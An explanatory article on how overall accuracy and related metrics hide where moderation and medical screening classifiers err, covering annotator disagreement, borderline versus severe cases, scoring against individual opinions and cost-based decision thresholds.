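# Errors on borderline cases in moderation and screening classifiers, and what aggregate accuracy hides

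## What does an accuracy figure leave out?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Social media platforms run classifiers on new posts to find the ones that break their rules, and hospitals run them on scans and patient records to find people who may be ill. Companies that offer AI models run classifiers called guard models on users' requests. In each setting, the classifier either flags a case or lets it pass.

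Buyers and regulators mostly judge moderation and screening classifiers by one overall number, often accuracy. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing Content Moderation “Accuracy” in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the Act never defines accuracy, so each platform can report whichever figure suits it best. Even an honestly reported figure counts every error the same, regardless of the case. A classifier that fails only on posts that experienced moderators would argue over can have the same accuracy as one that lets plain death threats through.

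### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers give each case a score, often an estimated probability that it belongs to the class of interest. The operator chooses a threshold and acts on the cases that reach it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A common recommendation is advanced surgery for women whose estimated risk is 10% or higher and conservative surgery for those below. Among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, the model put 578 at or above the threshold. Of these, 414 had a malignant tumour (true positives) and 164 did not (false positives). Of the 316 women below the threshold, 296 had a benign tumour (true negatives) and 20 had a malignant one (false negatives).

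Every case falls into one of those four groups, and the usual metrics all come from the four counts. The table compares ADNEX with a much cruder classifier that Wei and colleagues built to imitate automated moderation. This classifier removes comments that contain any of ten telltale words. They ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Annotators, the people who label items for training or testing a classifier, judged 5.9% of the comments toxic.

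| Metric | What it measures | ADNEX at 10% | Keyword filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were right | 79% | nearly 95% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that the classifier was right to flag | 72% | 58% |
| Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) | Share of the cases it should flag that it did flag | 95% | 33% |
| False positive rate | Share of the cases it should leave alone that it flagged | 36% | about 1.5% |
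| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays near the lower of the two | 0.82 | about 0.42 |

The filter is much more accurate than ADNEX, even though it missed two thirds of the toxic comments and ADNEX missed only 20 of 434 cancers. Toxic comments are rare, so nearly all of the filter's accuracy comes from leaving harmless comments alone. Google's teaching material on classification gives the extreme case, in which 1% of cases are positive and a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless. A filter that removed none of the news comments would have been 94.1% accurate, less than a percentage point below the real one. The false positive rate has a similar weakness. The filter's rate was only 1.5%, but harmless comments outnumber toxic ones so heavily that 42% of the comments it removed were harmless.

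All five figures hold for only one threshold. Raising it makes the classifier flag fewer cases, so false positives tend to fall and false negatives tend to rise. The area under the ROC curve, or ROC AUC, doesn't depend on a single threshold, because the curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. Google explains that the area equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. ADNEX has a ROC AUC of 0.91.

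Specialists disagree about how far to trust ROC AUC when positives are rare. Google's material suggests using the precision-recall curve instead. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) refutes the widespread claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally the better measure. Van Calster and colleagues also see no grounds for calling ROC AUC misleading, though they grant that it captures only part of a model's performance. If every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, the AUC would still be 0.91, but no woman would reach the 10% threshold.

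### What makes a case borderline

None of these metrics accounts for how hard a case was. A case is borderline if informed people disagree about which class it belongs to, or if the quantity that decides its class is close to a cut-off. Other cases are clear-cut. The usual way to find borderline cases is to give each item to several annotators and look for contested labels, which are those the annotators disagree on.

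Annotators often disagree about whether a comment is toxic. For *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three annotators read each of just under 3,000 Reddit comments in its thread and judged whether it might be toxic. Agreement averaged 0.42 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, and ranged from 0.32 for the German and Dutch comments to 0.60 for the Turkish ones. The share of disputed comments is probably smaller in ordinary traffic, because a language model had first picked out threads likely to contain toxicity.

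Annotators can split over a label for quite different reasons. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. It sorts the causes of disagreement by where the problem lies, because that determines how to fix it.

Annotators often disagree because the rule does not settle the case, and two careful people fill the gap differently. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026), which applied the streaming platform's own categories to chat messages, found harassment and profanity hard to tell apart and attributed part of the disagreement to the categories. A rule can also bundle two properties into one label. In *Beyond Hate*, Herrmann, Eder and colleagues (2026) took 2,030 memes from a benchmark whose only label is "hateful" and rated tone and content separately. They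 found that 13% were rude but tolerant and 6% were civil in tone but intolerant in content. Annotators who judge hate by tone could easily disagree with those who judge it by content on these memes, which make up about a fifth of the sample.

Then there are conflicts of value, where people understand the words alike and still judge them differently. Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don’t You Do It Right?*, examined tweets about covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter that five crowd-workers had labelled as offensive or not. For 1,518 tweets on which the vote had gone three to two, a linguist recorded the likeliest cause:

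| Likeliest cause of the split | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity (political sympathies, tolerance of swearing or of threats) | 996 | 66% |
| Wording that allows two readings, such as sarcasm | 302 | 20% |
| Missing information | 218 | 14% |
| Careless annotation | 2 | 0.1% |

These proportions are less reliable than they look. A second linguist who classified a sample of 200 tweets agreed with the first only moderately, about 40% of the tweets had more than one cause, and the linguists inferred political bias from how divisive the topic was. The scheme also has no category for disagreement caused by a vague guideline. One tweet calls the coming second wave of covid "a bitch". Sandri and colleagues count disagreement over such tweets as subjective, but a line on casual swearing in the guidelines would have settled the label. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions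 and finer categories for both subjectivity and thin instructions. These changes make labels consistent without reducing the underlying disagreement between people.

Rewriting the rule doesn't help when the case itself lacks the information needed to judge it. Sandri and colleagues give the example of a tweet that introduces "a farce in three parts" but is shown without the rest of its thread. Annotators tend to guess the missing context, and *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists differences in this inferred context as a separate reason for split votes. It also cites research in which people changed their judgement of most comments once they saw the background. The remedy is to show annotators more of the thread or drop the item.

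Numerical cut-offs produce borderline cases even when people agree on what the terms mean. Each news comment that Wei and colleagues used had at least ten annotators and counted as toxic if at least half of them labelled it toxic. Two nearly identical comments could therefore get different labels if one received five votes out of ten and the other four. In medicine, clinicians can also disagree about the cut-off itself. When asked where the threshold for ADNEX should lie, clinicians from several countries gave answers from 5% to 40%. A woman with an estimated 20% probability of malignancy would get either advanced or conservative surgery, depending on the threshold. The decision about her surgery is borderline, but her tumour is still either malignant or benign. A middling score from a classifier does not by itself show that informed people would disagree about the case.

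Finally, annotators can disagree on a clear case because one of them had a lapse of attention. Sandri and colleagues found almost no such slips, probably because their tweets came from a dataset with strict quality control. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024) attributed 41.5% of disagreements over labelling names in text to annotator error. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. *Consistency is Key* (2023) recommends asking the same annotator again later to separate slips from real differences of opinion. If two people each repeat their opposing answers, they probably hold different views, whereas a changed answer suggests a slip or an unclear item. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of only 56 papers that report such a check, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of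 computational linguistics.

Disagreement among annotators is decent but not conclusive evidence that a case is borderline. Schouten and colleagues re-examined 47 English comments to find out why annotators had described the implied message differently. Depending on the question, the annotators had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments. After the researchers corrected slips and counted different answers as agreeing when both were true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from differences in interpretation. Unanimous labels can also mislead, since annotators may all misread an instruction in the same way. Xu and Jurgens observe that a text can be unambiguous under one wording of the task and ambiguous under another, so whether a post is borderline depends on the rule as well as the post.

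### Ambiguity and severity

How doubtful a case is doesn't determine how much harm it would do. One tweet that Sandri and colleagues classed as missing its context ends with "Please anonymous take them out". This could be a call to kill someone, which would be grave, or an appeal to the hacker group Anonymous to knock an account offline, and nobody can tell which without the thread. By contrast, a lone swear word clearly breaks a rule that forbids swearing but does little harm.

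People can easily confuse the probability that content is harmful with the severity of the harm when they read a classifier's score. Google warns developers in *Safety settings*, its guide to the filters on its Gemini models, that the filters block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm is. For example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability than "The robot slashed me up", though a reader might consider the second more severe. The filters described in *Safety and content filters*, the equivalent guide for Google's cloud service, score each category of harm separately for probability and severity.

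Annotation schemes can record severity separately from disagreement about a item's meaning, or combine them in one scale. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026), a collection of song lyrics, defines severity by content. A single profanity is mild, sustained glorification or a general threat is moderate, and explicit violence, named targets or incitement is severe. These levels don't depend on whether annotators agree. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), a study of harmful videos, gave low severity to humorous or satirical treatments and high severity to explicit harm, but reserved medium severity for videos "where interpretation was mixed". One example is a video that one viewer took for parody and another found indistinguishable from serious hate speech. "Medium" fits neither reading, so anyone who later uses the scale to count the severe cases a classifier missed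 will leave out videos that were severe on one reading.

### Two classifiers with the same figures

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts in a day, and a panel of reviewers has divided them into four groups, called strata, to evaluate separately. The numbers are invented but not unusual. Two classifiers, A and B, each make 1,302 errors.

| Stratum | Posts | Errors of A | Errors of B |
|---|---|---|---|
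| Clearly harmless | 96,000 | 192 (0.2%) | 592 (0.6%) |
| Borderline harmless | 2,000 | 600 (30%) | 200 (10%) |
| Clearly violating | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 310 (31%) |
| Borderline violating | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| *All false positives* | 98,000 | 792 | 792 |
| *All false negatives* | 2,000 | 510 | 510 |

Both classifiers have an accuracy of 98.7%, a precision of 65.3%, a recall of 74.5%, an F1 of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.8%. A classifier that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 98.0%, only 0.7 percentage points lower. More sophisticated metrics of the same kind do not distinguish A from B, because the eleven classification measures that Van Calster and colleagues review all derive from the same four counts. The same researchers note that F1 also changes if the labels are swapped. Here it would rise from 0.70 to 0.99 if the platform treated "harmless" as the positive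 class.

ROC AUC could differ between the two classifiers because it depends on the scores behind their decisions, but it would still be a poor measure of performance on borderline posts. Pairing each of the 2,000 violating posts with each of the 98,000 harmless ones gives 196 million pairs, and only 2 million of these, about 1%, consist of two borderline posts. A classifier that ranked those 2 million pairs at random would score only 0.005 below one that ranked them perfectly, other things equal.

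The two systems tend to err on different kinds of posts. A misses 1% of the clear violations and half of the borderline ones, and 84% of its errors are on borderline posts. B misses 31% of the clear violations and 20% of the borderline ones, and only 31% of its errors are on borderline posts. Which system scores better therefore depends on the test set. If the platform's engineers discard every post with a contested label before testing, as some teams do to get clean data, A has a recall of 99% and B has a recall of 69%. If they test only on the 3,000 borderline posts, A's accuracy is 63% and B's is 87%.

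A makes almost no obvious errors, but that alone does not make it the better classifier, because the strata sort posts by clarity, not severity. The 310 clear violations that B lets through might be death threats or single swear words. The 500 borderline violations that A lets through might be tasteless jokes, or they might include real calls to violence that were ambiguous only because the thread was missing. A also removes three times as many borderline harmless posts as B, while B removes three times as many plainly harmless ones as A. Which classifier is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and on whether the labels of the 3,000 borderline posts are reliable enough for a disagreement with them to count as an error.

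## Do mistakes gather on borderline cases, and are they all mistakes?

Most classifiers err more often on borderline cases than on clear-cut ones, and part of the reason is simple probability. Let p be the probability that a case belongs to the positive class, given everything the classifier can see about it. The best policy is to flag the case only if p is above one half. A classifier that always did this would still be wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), so it would err on 2% of cases with p = 0.98 and on 45% of cases with p = 0.55. Those errors can be reduced only with more information about the case, such as the rest of the thread that a comment came from, and not with more training data.

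When the label is a majority vote, some of the uncertainty comes from which annotators voted. Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call a comment toxic. A random panel of five would then label it toxic about 68% of the time, so even the ideal classifier, which flags it, is wrong 32% of the time. If 90% would call it toxic, the ideal classifier is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Real classifiers also make errors that an ideal classifier would not. A lemma in *Near-Exponential Convergence Rates for kNN Classification based on Boltzmann Margin* (2026) shows that whenever a classifier is wrong, either the ideal classifier is wrong too or the two disagree. Disagreements are also more likely near p = 0.5, because an estimate of p that is off by 0.1 can change the decision only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6. But those disagreements reduce accuracy only slightly. Choosing the less likely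 label raises the chance of error from 45% to 55% at p = 0.55, and from 2% to 98% at p = 0.98. Errors on clear-cut cases are therefore rarer, but a better classifier would avoid nearly all of them.

In principle, one can estimate how many of a classifier's errors were unavoidable by taking the share of annotators who labelled each test item positive as its probability p of being positive, then averaging min(p, 1 − p) over the test set. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that this estimate can be badly wrong if subjective judgement distorts the shares. Calibrating them, so that items given 70% turn out positive 70% of the time, is not enough. If half of a test set is positive, a forecast of 50% for every item is perfectly calibrated, but it implies that half of all decisions must be wrong, even if every item is obvious to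 a human reader.

### Why classifiers fail on easy cases

A case that is easy for people can still get a borderline score from a classifier, or a confident score for the wrong label. One cause is a shortcut, a feature that correlated with the right answer in training but doesn't determine it. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) cites research on classifiers that flagged comments as hateful because they contained the word "gay".

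Large language models seem to take subtler shortcuts. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) had several models classify sentences about controversial topics as arguing for a position, against it or not at all. On the death penalty, 43% of the three best models' errors were sentences containing no argument that the models labelled as opposition. On marijuana legalisation, the most common error was labelling such sentences as support. Pietroń and colleagues suspect that the models associate each topic with a dominant stance and assign that stance to sentences that only describe something.

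Unfamiliar inputs also cause errors. Kumar and colleagues describe a classifier for abusive comments at Yahoo that got worse over time, partly because the vocabulary of abuse changed. A classifier trained last year can miss an insult coined last month, even when the insult is clear to its target.

Rare subtypes of violation cause errors even when nothing has changed since training. Training usually minimises the average error, and a subtype that makes up one in a thousand examples adds very little to that average. A classifier is most likely to miss these violations when they lack telltale words, because it can't recognise them by their resemblance to more common ones.

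### Error rates where annotators split

Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, were among the first to measure how much worse classifiers perform when annotators disagree on the label. They collected 10,753 tweets on the three topics that Sandri and colleagues later examined, and had five crowd-workers judge whether each tweet was offensive. Their best classifier had an F1 of 0.86 on tweets with unanimous labels, 0.77 where four of the five annotators agreed, and 0.57 where the vote was three to two. *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) found the same decline in several other models.

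Leonardelli and colleagues also re-annotated 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most systems had scored above 0.90. Annotators split three to two on only 113 of these tweets, just under 10%. On those, 81 of the competing systems averaged an F1 of 0.66, against 0.92 on the unanimous tweets. Leonardelli and colleagues estimated that about 12% of ordinary tweets on their topics would split annotators this way, so the competition wasn't unusually easy. The systems scored high mainly because clear-cut tweets are so common.

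Contested labels still carry some information. Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets whose annotators had split three to two, and it reached an F1 of 0.64. The F1 fell to 0.51 when they replaced those labels with random ones.

*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports a more extreme result from ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 human judgements on each of 4,645 examples. Most of the examples test whether one sentence follows from another. The best models of the time were almost perfect where people agreed and barely better than guessing where they didn't. The selection of examples exaggerates the problem, because they were chosen partly for model errors. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that they were examples on which the original annotators had split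 or model predictions had been far from the majority label.

Newer models show the same pattern. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a language model judged turns in conversations that five people had also rated. On a yes-or-no scale, its agreement with the people's verdict was 0.93 where all five gave the same rating, but 0.76 where the winning rating had only two votes.

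### Similar scores, opposite errors

Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, looked more closely at which errors models make. They built MuDAS, a dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, and had three native speakers of each comment's dialect judge whether it was sexist. All three annotators agreed on 66% of the comments.

Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested classifiers against the majority labels. They trained two encoders, AraBERT and MARBERT, which are relatively small language models, on MuDAS itself. They also tested five large language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four built for Arabic, giving each the annotators' definition of sexism and a few examples. The encoders and GPT-5.6 Terra were wrong on 30% to 45% of contested comments, depending on the model and dialect, and on 9% to 23% of unanimous ones. With three annotators, a contested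 label always rests on a two-to-one vote, so an annotator picked at random would disagree with it a third of the time. On contested comments, these three models did about as well as that annotator or somewhat worse.

A higher error rate on contested comments doesn't mean that most errors fall there. Contested comments made up 31% of the combined test set. At error rates in the middle of the two ranges, they would account for only about half of all errors, because there were more than twice as many unanimous comments. (The ratio of error rate to normalized excess cost, which *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proposes, gives a single figure for how far errors concentrate on cases with low costs.)

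On the combined test set, GPT-5.6 Terra and AraBERT had similar Macro-F1 scores (the average of the F1 scores for sexist comments and for other comments), at 0.80 and 0.77, but their errors differed. False positives made up 71% to 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors, against 42% to 58% for AraBERT and the other encoders. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged more than half of the comments that only one of the three annotators had called sexist. The encoders did worst on comments that two annotators had called sexist. They also missed 12% to 26% of the comments that all three had called sexist, compared with 3% to 11% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

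Many of these errors were on clear-cut comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga sorted 245 errors by type, including 89 false positives that only GPT-5.6 Terra made. Of those 89 comments, 35 gave religious advice on modesty, such as telling women that the hijab is an obligation. All three annotators had judged 23 of those 35 not sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga also examined 73 sexist comments that both encoders missed and GPT-5.6 Terra caught, of which 35 had unanimous labels. Most of the 73 had no open insults but, for example, prescribed roles for women or buried a generalisation in a longer story. The encoders were trained on only about 1,500 comments per dialect, which may have been too few for them to learn to recognise this kind of sexism. Only one person sorted the errors. Because correctly classified comments weren't sorted, the counts don't show how often each kind of comment is misclassified.

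The four Arabic models are an exception. On Egyptian comments, their error rate was about as high for unanimous comments as for contested ones, or higher. They flagged so many comments that they were often wrong about ones no annotator considered sexist. Errors gather on borderline cases only if the classifier is reasonably good at the easy ones.

People disagree more about comments with middling scores, but the link is loose. In a pilot study for their 2021 survey, Kumar and colleagues compared human ratings with scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Raters' agreement was 90% for comments that scored below 0.1 and about 65% for those that scored between 0.5 and 0.6. But in MuDAS, no model could reliably identify the contested comments. The best ROC AUC was 0.67, and a simple word-frequency model reached 0.60.

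### The boundary between hateful and offensive

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts, each labelled by three crowd-workers as hate speech, offensive or normal. A standard classifier trained on the majority labels had an overall accuracy of 69%, which hides the difference between its accuracy on posts with unanimous labels (80%) and on the others (58%).

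Training on the full votes, so that a two-to-one split counted as two thirds hate speech and one third offensive, made no significant difference. A third model learned to predict individual annotators' votes and averaged the predictions. It was right on 83% of unanimous posts but only 55% of contested ones.

Annotators disagreed on 950 of the test posts. On 405 of these (42.6%), they were divided between hate speech and offensive, with nobody choosing normal. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at this boundary. Their significance test is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It compares how often annotators disagreed on posts of each class, which was 68% for offensive posts, 51% for hate speech and 36% for normal posts. One would expect offensive posts to have the highest rate anyway, because offensive is the middle category and annotators can dispute it from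 both sides.

Whether those 405 posts are borderline also depends on what the classifier is for. They are borderline if a platform removes hate speech but only hides offensive posts. If it removes both, all three annotators' labels lead to removal, and users won't notice if the classifier confuses the two labels. The difficult posts for that platform are among the other 545, where at least one annotator chose normal.

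Careless annotation probably doesn't explain most of the disagreements over whether a post is hate speech or offensive. HateXplain's annotators marked the words they based their labels on. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels for these posts, more than half of the marked words were the same. These pairs seem to have noticed the same things but set different thresholds for hate speech. Some of their disagreements could still be slips, since two people can mark the same slur and one can still choose the wrong label. With only three annotators per post, Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't separate slips from real differences of judgement.

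The standard classifier's errors on the 405 posts were hard to detect from its confidence, which averaged 0.71 when it was wrong. The model that averaged over annotators had a lower average confidence when wrong, 0.50, but it made more errors.

### When the label is wrong

So far, an error has meant a mismatch with the majority label. Pietroń and colleagues checked how many of the mismatches in their study were actually the model's mistakes. GPT-5.2 disagreed with the labels on 442 of 2,000 sentences about abortion, taken from a dataset labelled by crowd-workers. One annotator relabelled all 442 and noted which were borderline, meaning that they could plausibly be classified differently.

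| Kind of sentence | Disagreements | New label differs from the original | New label matches GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 205 | 90 (43.9%) | 83 |
| Not borderline | 237 | 6 (2.5%) | 4 |

On clear-cut sentences, a mismatch with the label was almost always a real error, but on borderline sentences the review overturned the original label nearly half the time, usually in the model's favour. Even so, 355 of the 442 mismatches still counted as errors by GPT-5.2, and more than half of the mismatches were on sentences the reviewer found clear.

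If the 87 labels changed in GPT-5.2's favour counted as correct, its accuracy on the abortion sentences would rise from 78% to 82%. The 82% is probably too high, because the annotator reviewed only sentences where the model and the original label disagreed, and so could not find those where both were wrong. The contrast between 43.9% and 2.5% may also be exaggerated. The same person decided which sentences were borderline and which labels to change, and someone who disagrees with a label is more likely to call the sentence borderline. Pietroń and colleagues call the exercise a limited pilot and conclude only that their accuracy figures may not fully reflect how well the models perform.

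### Scoring against each person

A second review can correct a mistaken label, but it can't resolve a disagreement between annotators who understand a comment and judge it differently. A majority label of "toxic" then means only that more annotators considered the comment toxic than didn't, and a six-to-four vote produces the same label as a ten-to-nil vote.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) propose scoring a classifier against each person's opinion instead. They first separate stable opinions from slips, defining an annotator's stable opinion as the label he or she would give most often if asked about the same item many times. They illustrate the method with a Jigsaw toxicity dataset of 1.8 million comments, most of which have four to ten annotators.

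1. **Estimate how often annotators contradict themselves.** Some annotators in the Jigsaw data judged the same comment twice. If each answer has a probability f of being a slip, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a slip, which happens with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2. Gordon and colleagues calculate this separately for comments with different levels of disagreement. In the group where 55% to 60% of votes were for toxic, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so f is about 0.18.

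2. **Recover the stable opinions.** If a share v of the votes was for toxic, the estimated share of people whose stable opinion is "toxic" is (v − f) / (1 − 2f). For a comment with six votes out of ten, this gives about 65%. The minority shrinks from 40% to 35%, because some of its votes were probably slips. If f is larger than the minority's share, the method treats the comment as unanimous.

3. **Build a new test set.** For each comment, draw about ten labels at random in the estimated proportions.

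4. **Score the classifier against every label.** The classifier still makes one decision per comment, but the method now compares that decision with all ten labels. Flagging the six-to-four comment is right for about 65% of people and wrong for 35%. Leaving it up is worse, and no decision satisfies everyone.

Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an "oracle", an imaginary classifier that predicts every majority label correctly, and to a real model with a popular design from Jigsaw's public competition.

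| Classifier and standard | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, against majority labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Oracle, against individual opinions | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Real model, against majority labels | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Real model, against individual opinions | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The best published model for this task had a ROC AUC of 0.95 against majority labels. A perfect predictor of those labels gets only 0.73 against individual opinions, mainly because its recall is so low. In an invented example, ten people rate 100 comments. Eight of them consider 5 of the comments toxic, two consider another 20 toxic, and nobody objects to the remaining 75. The perfect predictor flags only the 5 comments that a majority considers toxic, so it matches 40 of the 80 individual opinions that a comment is toxic. The other 40 belong to people who were outvoted on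 the 20 comments, so recall is 50%. Precision is 80%, since 10 of the 50 opinions on flagged comments were that the comment was fine.

The oracle answers only yes or no, so its ROC AUC is the average of its recall and the share of "not toxic" opinions that it matches. In the example these are 50% and 99%, which gives 0.74. Yet the oracle's decisions match 95% of all 1,000 opinions. Someone who saw only the ROC AUC would think that its decisions disagreed with people's opinions far more often.

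Gordon and colleagues call the oracle's results the highest scores that any classifier could achieve. This is true of accuracy but not of ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks comments. Suppose a classifier in the same example gave each comment a score equal to the share of people who find it toxic: 0.8, 0.2 or 0. Its ROC AUC would be 0.95. Gordon and colleagues have good reason to focus on yes-or-no decisions, because a platform must eventually either remove a comment or leave it up. But the drop from 0.95 to 0.73 combines two changes, from majority labels to individual opinions and from graded scores to yes-or-no decisions, so it doesn't show that toxicity classifiers are only slightly better than chance.

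The size of the drop also depends on how one estimates the slips. When too few annotators have judged an item twice, Gordon and colleagues infer f from patterns across annotators. On the Jigsaw data, this alternative gives the oracle a ROC AUC of 0.81 instead of 0.73. They also tested the method on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, which gives a better idea of those annotators' stable opinions. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy against those opinions, and 36% of the gap in ROC AUC, so most of the discrepancy remained.

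The contrast between tasks is more robust than any single figure. Under the same method, an oracle is 99.7% accurate at identifying which sense of a word a sentence uses, 91% at recognising objects in small images, 80% at rating adult content, and 63% at judging the credibility of news articles, though the last dataset has only 50 articles. A majority label is a good standard for the first two tasks but a poor summary of opinion for the other two.

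A survey suggests the same without any statistical correction. Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 Americans to rate 20 comments each. When Perspective gave a comment a 90% probability of being toxic, only half of the participants agreed.

### Does a written policy settle the matter?

A platform could object that this doesn't apply to its classifier, because the platform enforces a written policy, not its users' opinions. If the policy forbids a post, removing it is correct, however many people would have left it up.

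*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which people give their own judgement, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a given rule. Both *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) and *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) recommend the prescriptive kind for training moderation systems. By that standard, the drop to 0.73 measures how many people would object to a classifier's decisions, not how often the classifier misapplied a rule.

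A rule only helps annotators agree if it is detailed enough. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms* reports an experiment in which three groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally found each tweet hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third did the same with only a short definition. The kappa for agreement was 0.78 with the detailed guidelines but only 0.15 with the short definition, no better than in the group that gave personal opinions. A platform with a one-paragraph policy on hate speech is therefore, in effect, collecting its annotators' personal opinions.

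In Stanford HAI's *Why AI Struggles To Recognize Toxic Speech on Social Media* (2021), Gordon answers the objection by saying that precise definitions may not solve the problem, because annotators end up suppressing their real views to give the "right" answer. This is a weak argument about enforcement, since applying a rule requires setting one's own views aside. It is a better argument about user satisfaction, because a platform that collects only prescriptive labels will not learn how many of its users reject the outcome.

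Good guidelines reduce disagreement but don't eliminate it. The MuDAS annotators had guidelines that described eight types of sexism and contrasted similar sexist and harmless comments. They correctly labeled 98% of the clear test cases hidden among the comments, and when they saw a comment again, they gave the same answer 93% of the time. They still disagreed with each other on a third of the comments. Reddit moderators, who enforce their communities' rules every day, also disagree about some removals.

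When a policy can be read either way on a borderline case, a majority vote among annotators doesn't settle it, since the next three annotators might vote the other way. A classifier's disagreement with the majority label is therefore not evidence that it broke the rule. The platform first has to decide how to read the rule, preferably by having the people responsible for the policy settle a few typical examples. After that, a departure from the chosen reading is an error, even if many users would have preferred it.

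## Is a mistake on a borderline case cheap or costly?

Once a platform has settled which of its classifier's decisions count as errors, it still has to decide how much each error matters. Some people think errors on borderline cases matter little, while others think they matter a lot.

One view is that errors on borderline cases do little harm. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* argues that "either classification is defensible" when annotators split six to four on whether a comment is toxic, whereas a mistake on a comment they all agree about is "a clear failure". A clear failure also damages trust, because a user who sees an open death threat stay online will doubt the system's other decisions. Few people would blame the system for a decision that half of experienced moderators would have made too.

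The opposing view judges an error by its effect on the person harmed. A real threat is just as dangerous to its target when annotators disagree about it. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) argues similarly that the harm to people whose posts a model wrongly removes is "no less severe if the same prediction undid an error elsewhere".

### What a wrong choice costs

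Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_FN the cost of missing a harmful case and C_FP the cost of flagging a harmless one. Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the case alone then has an expected cost of p·C_FN, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_FP. The regret of picking the worse option is the difference:

regret = |p·C_FN − (1 − p)·C_FP|

The regret is zero when flagging and not flagging have the same expected cost, which happens at p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). Elkan (2001) derived the general form of this threshold in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The operator should flag cases above p* and not those below it. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold. If the costs are equal, p* is one half and an evenly split case has no regret, so the people who call borderline errors cheap are right in that situation.

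Now suppose that a miss costs 20 and a false alarm costs 1. The threshold falls to 1/21, or 4.8%.

| Probability of harm | Expected cost of leaving it | Expected cost of flagging it | Better decision | Regret of the other decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.40 | 0.98 | Leave | 0.58 |
| 4.8% | 0.95 | 0.95 | Either | 0 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.90 | Flag | 1.10 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 0.50 | Flag | 9.50 |
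| 95% | 19.00 | 0.05 | Flag | 18.95 |

At these costs, an evenly split case should clearly be flagged. Missing it costs 9.5, which is half as much as missing a case that is 95% certain to be harmful, but 16 times as much as flagging one that is 98% certain to be harmless. A borderline miss can therefore be far worse than a clear-cut false alarm. The decision is close only when the probability of harm is around 4.8%, where most people would say that the post was almost certainly fine. If the costs were reversed, the threshold would be 95.2%, and the evenly split case should clearly be left up.

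A decision recorded as an error may still have been a good one. When a post has a 40% probability of being harmful, the expected loss is 0.6 from removing it and 8 from leaving it up. If a review later finds that the post was harmless, the removal counts as a false positive, even though it was the right choice given what the platform knew.

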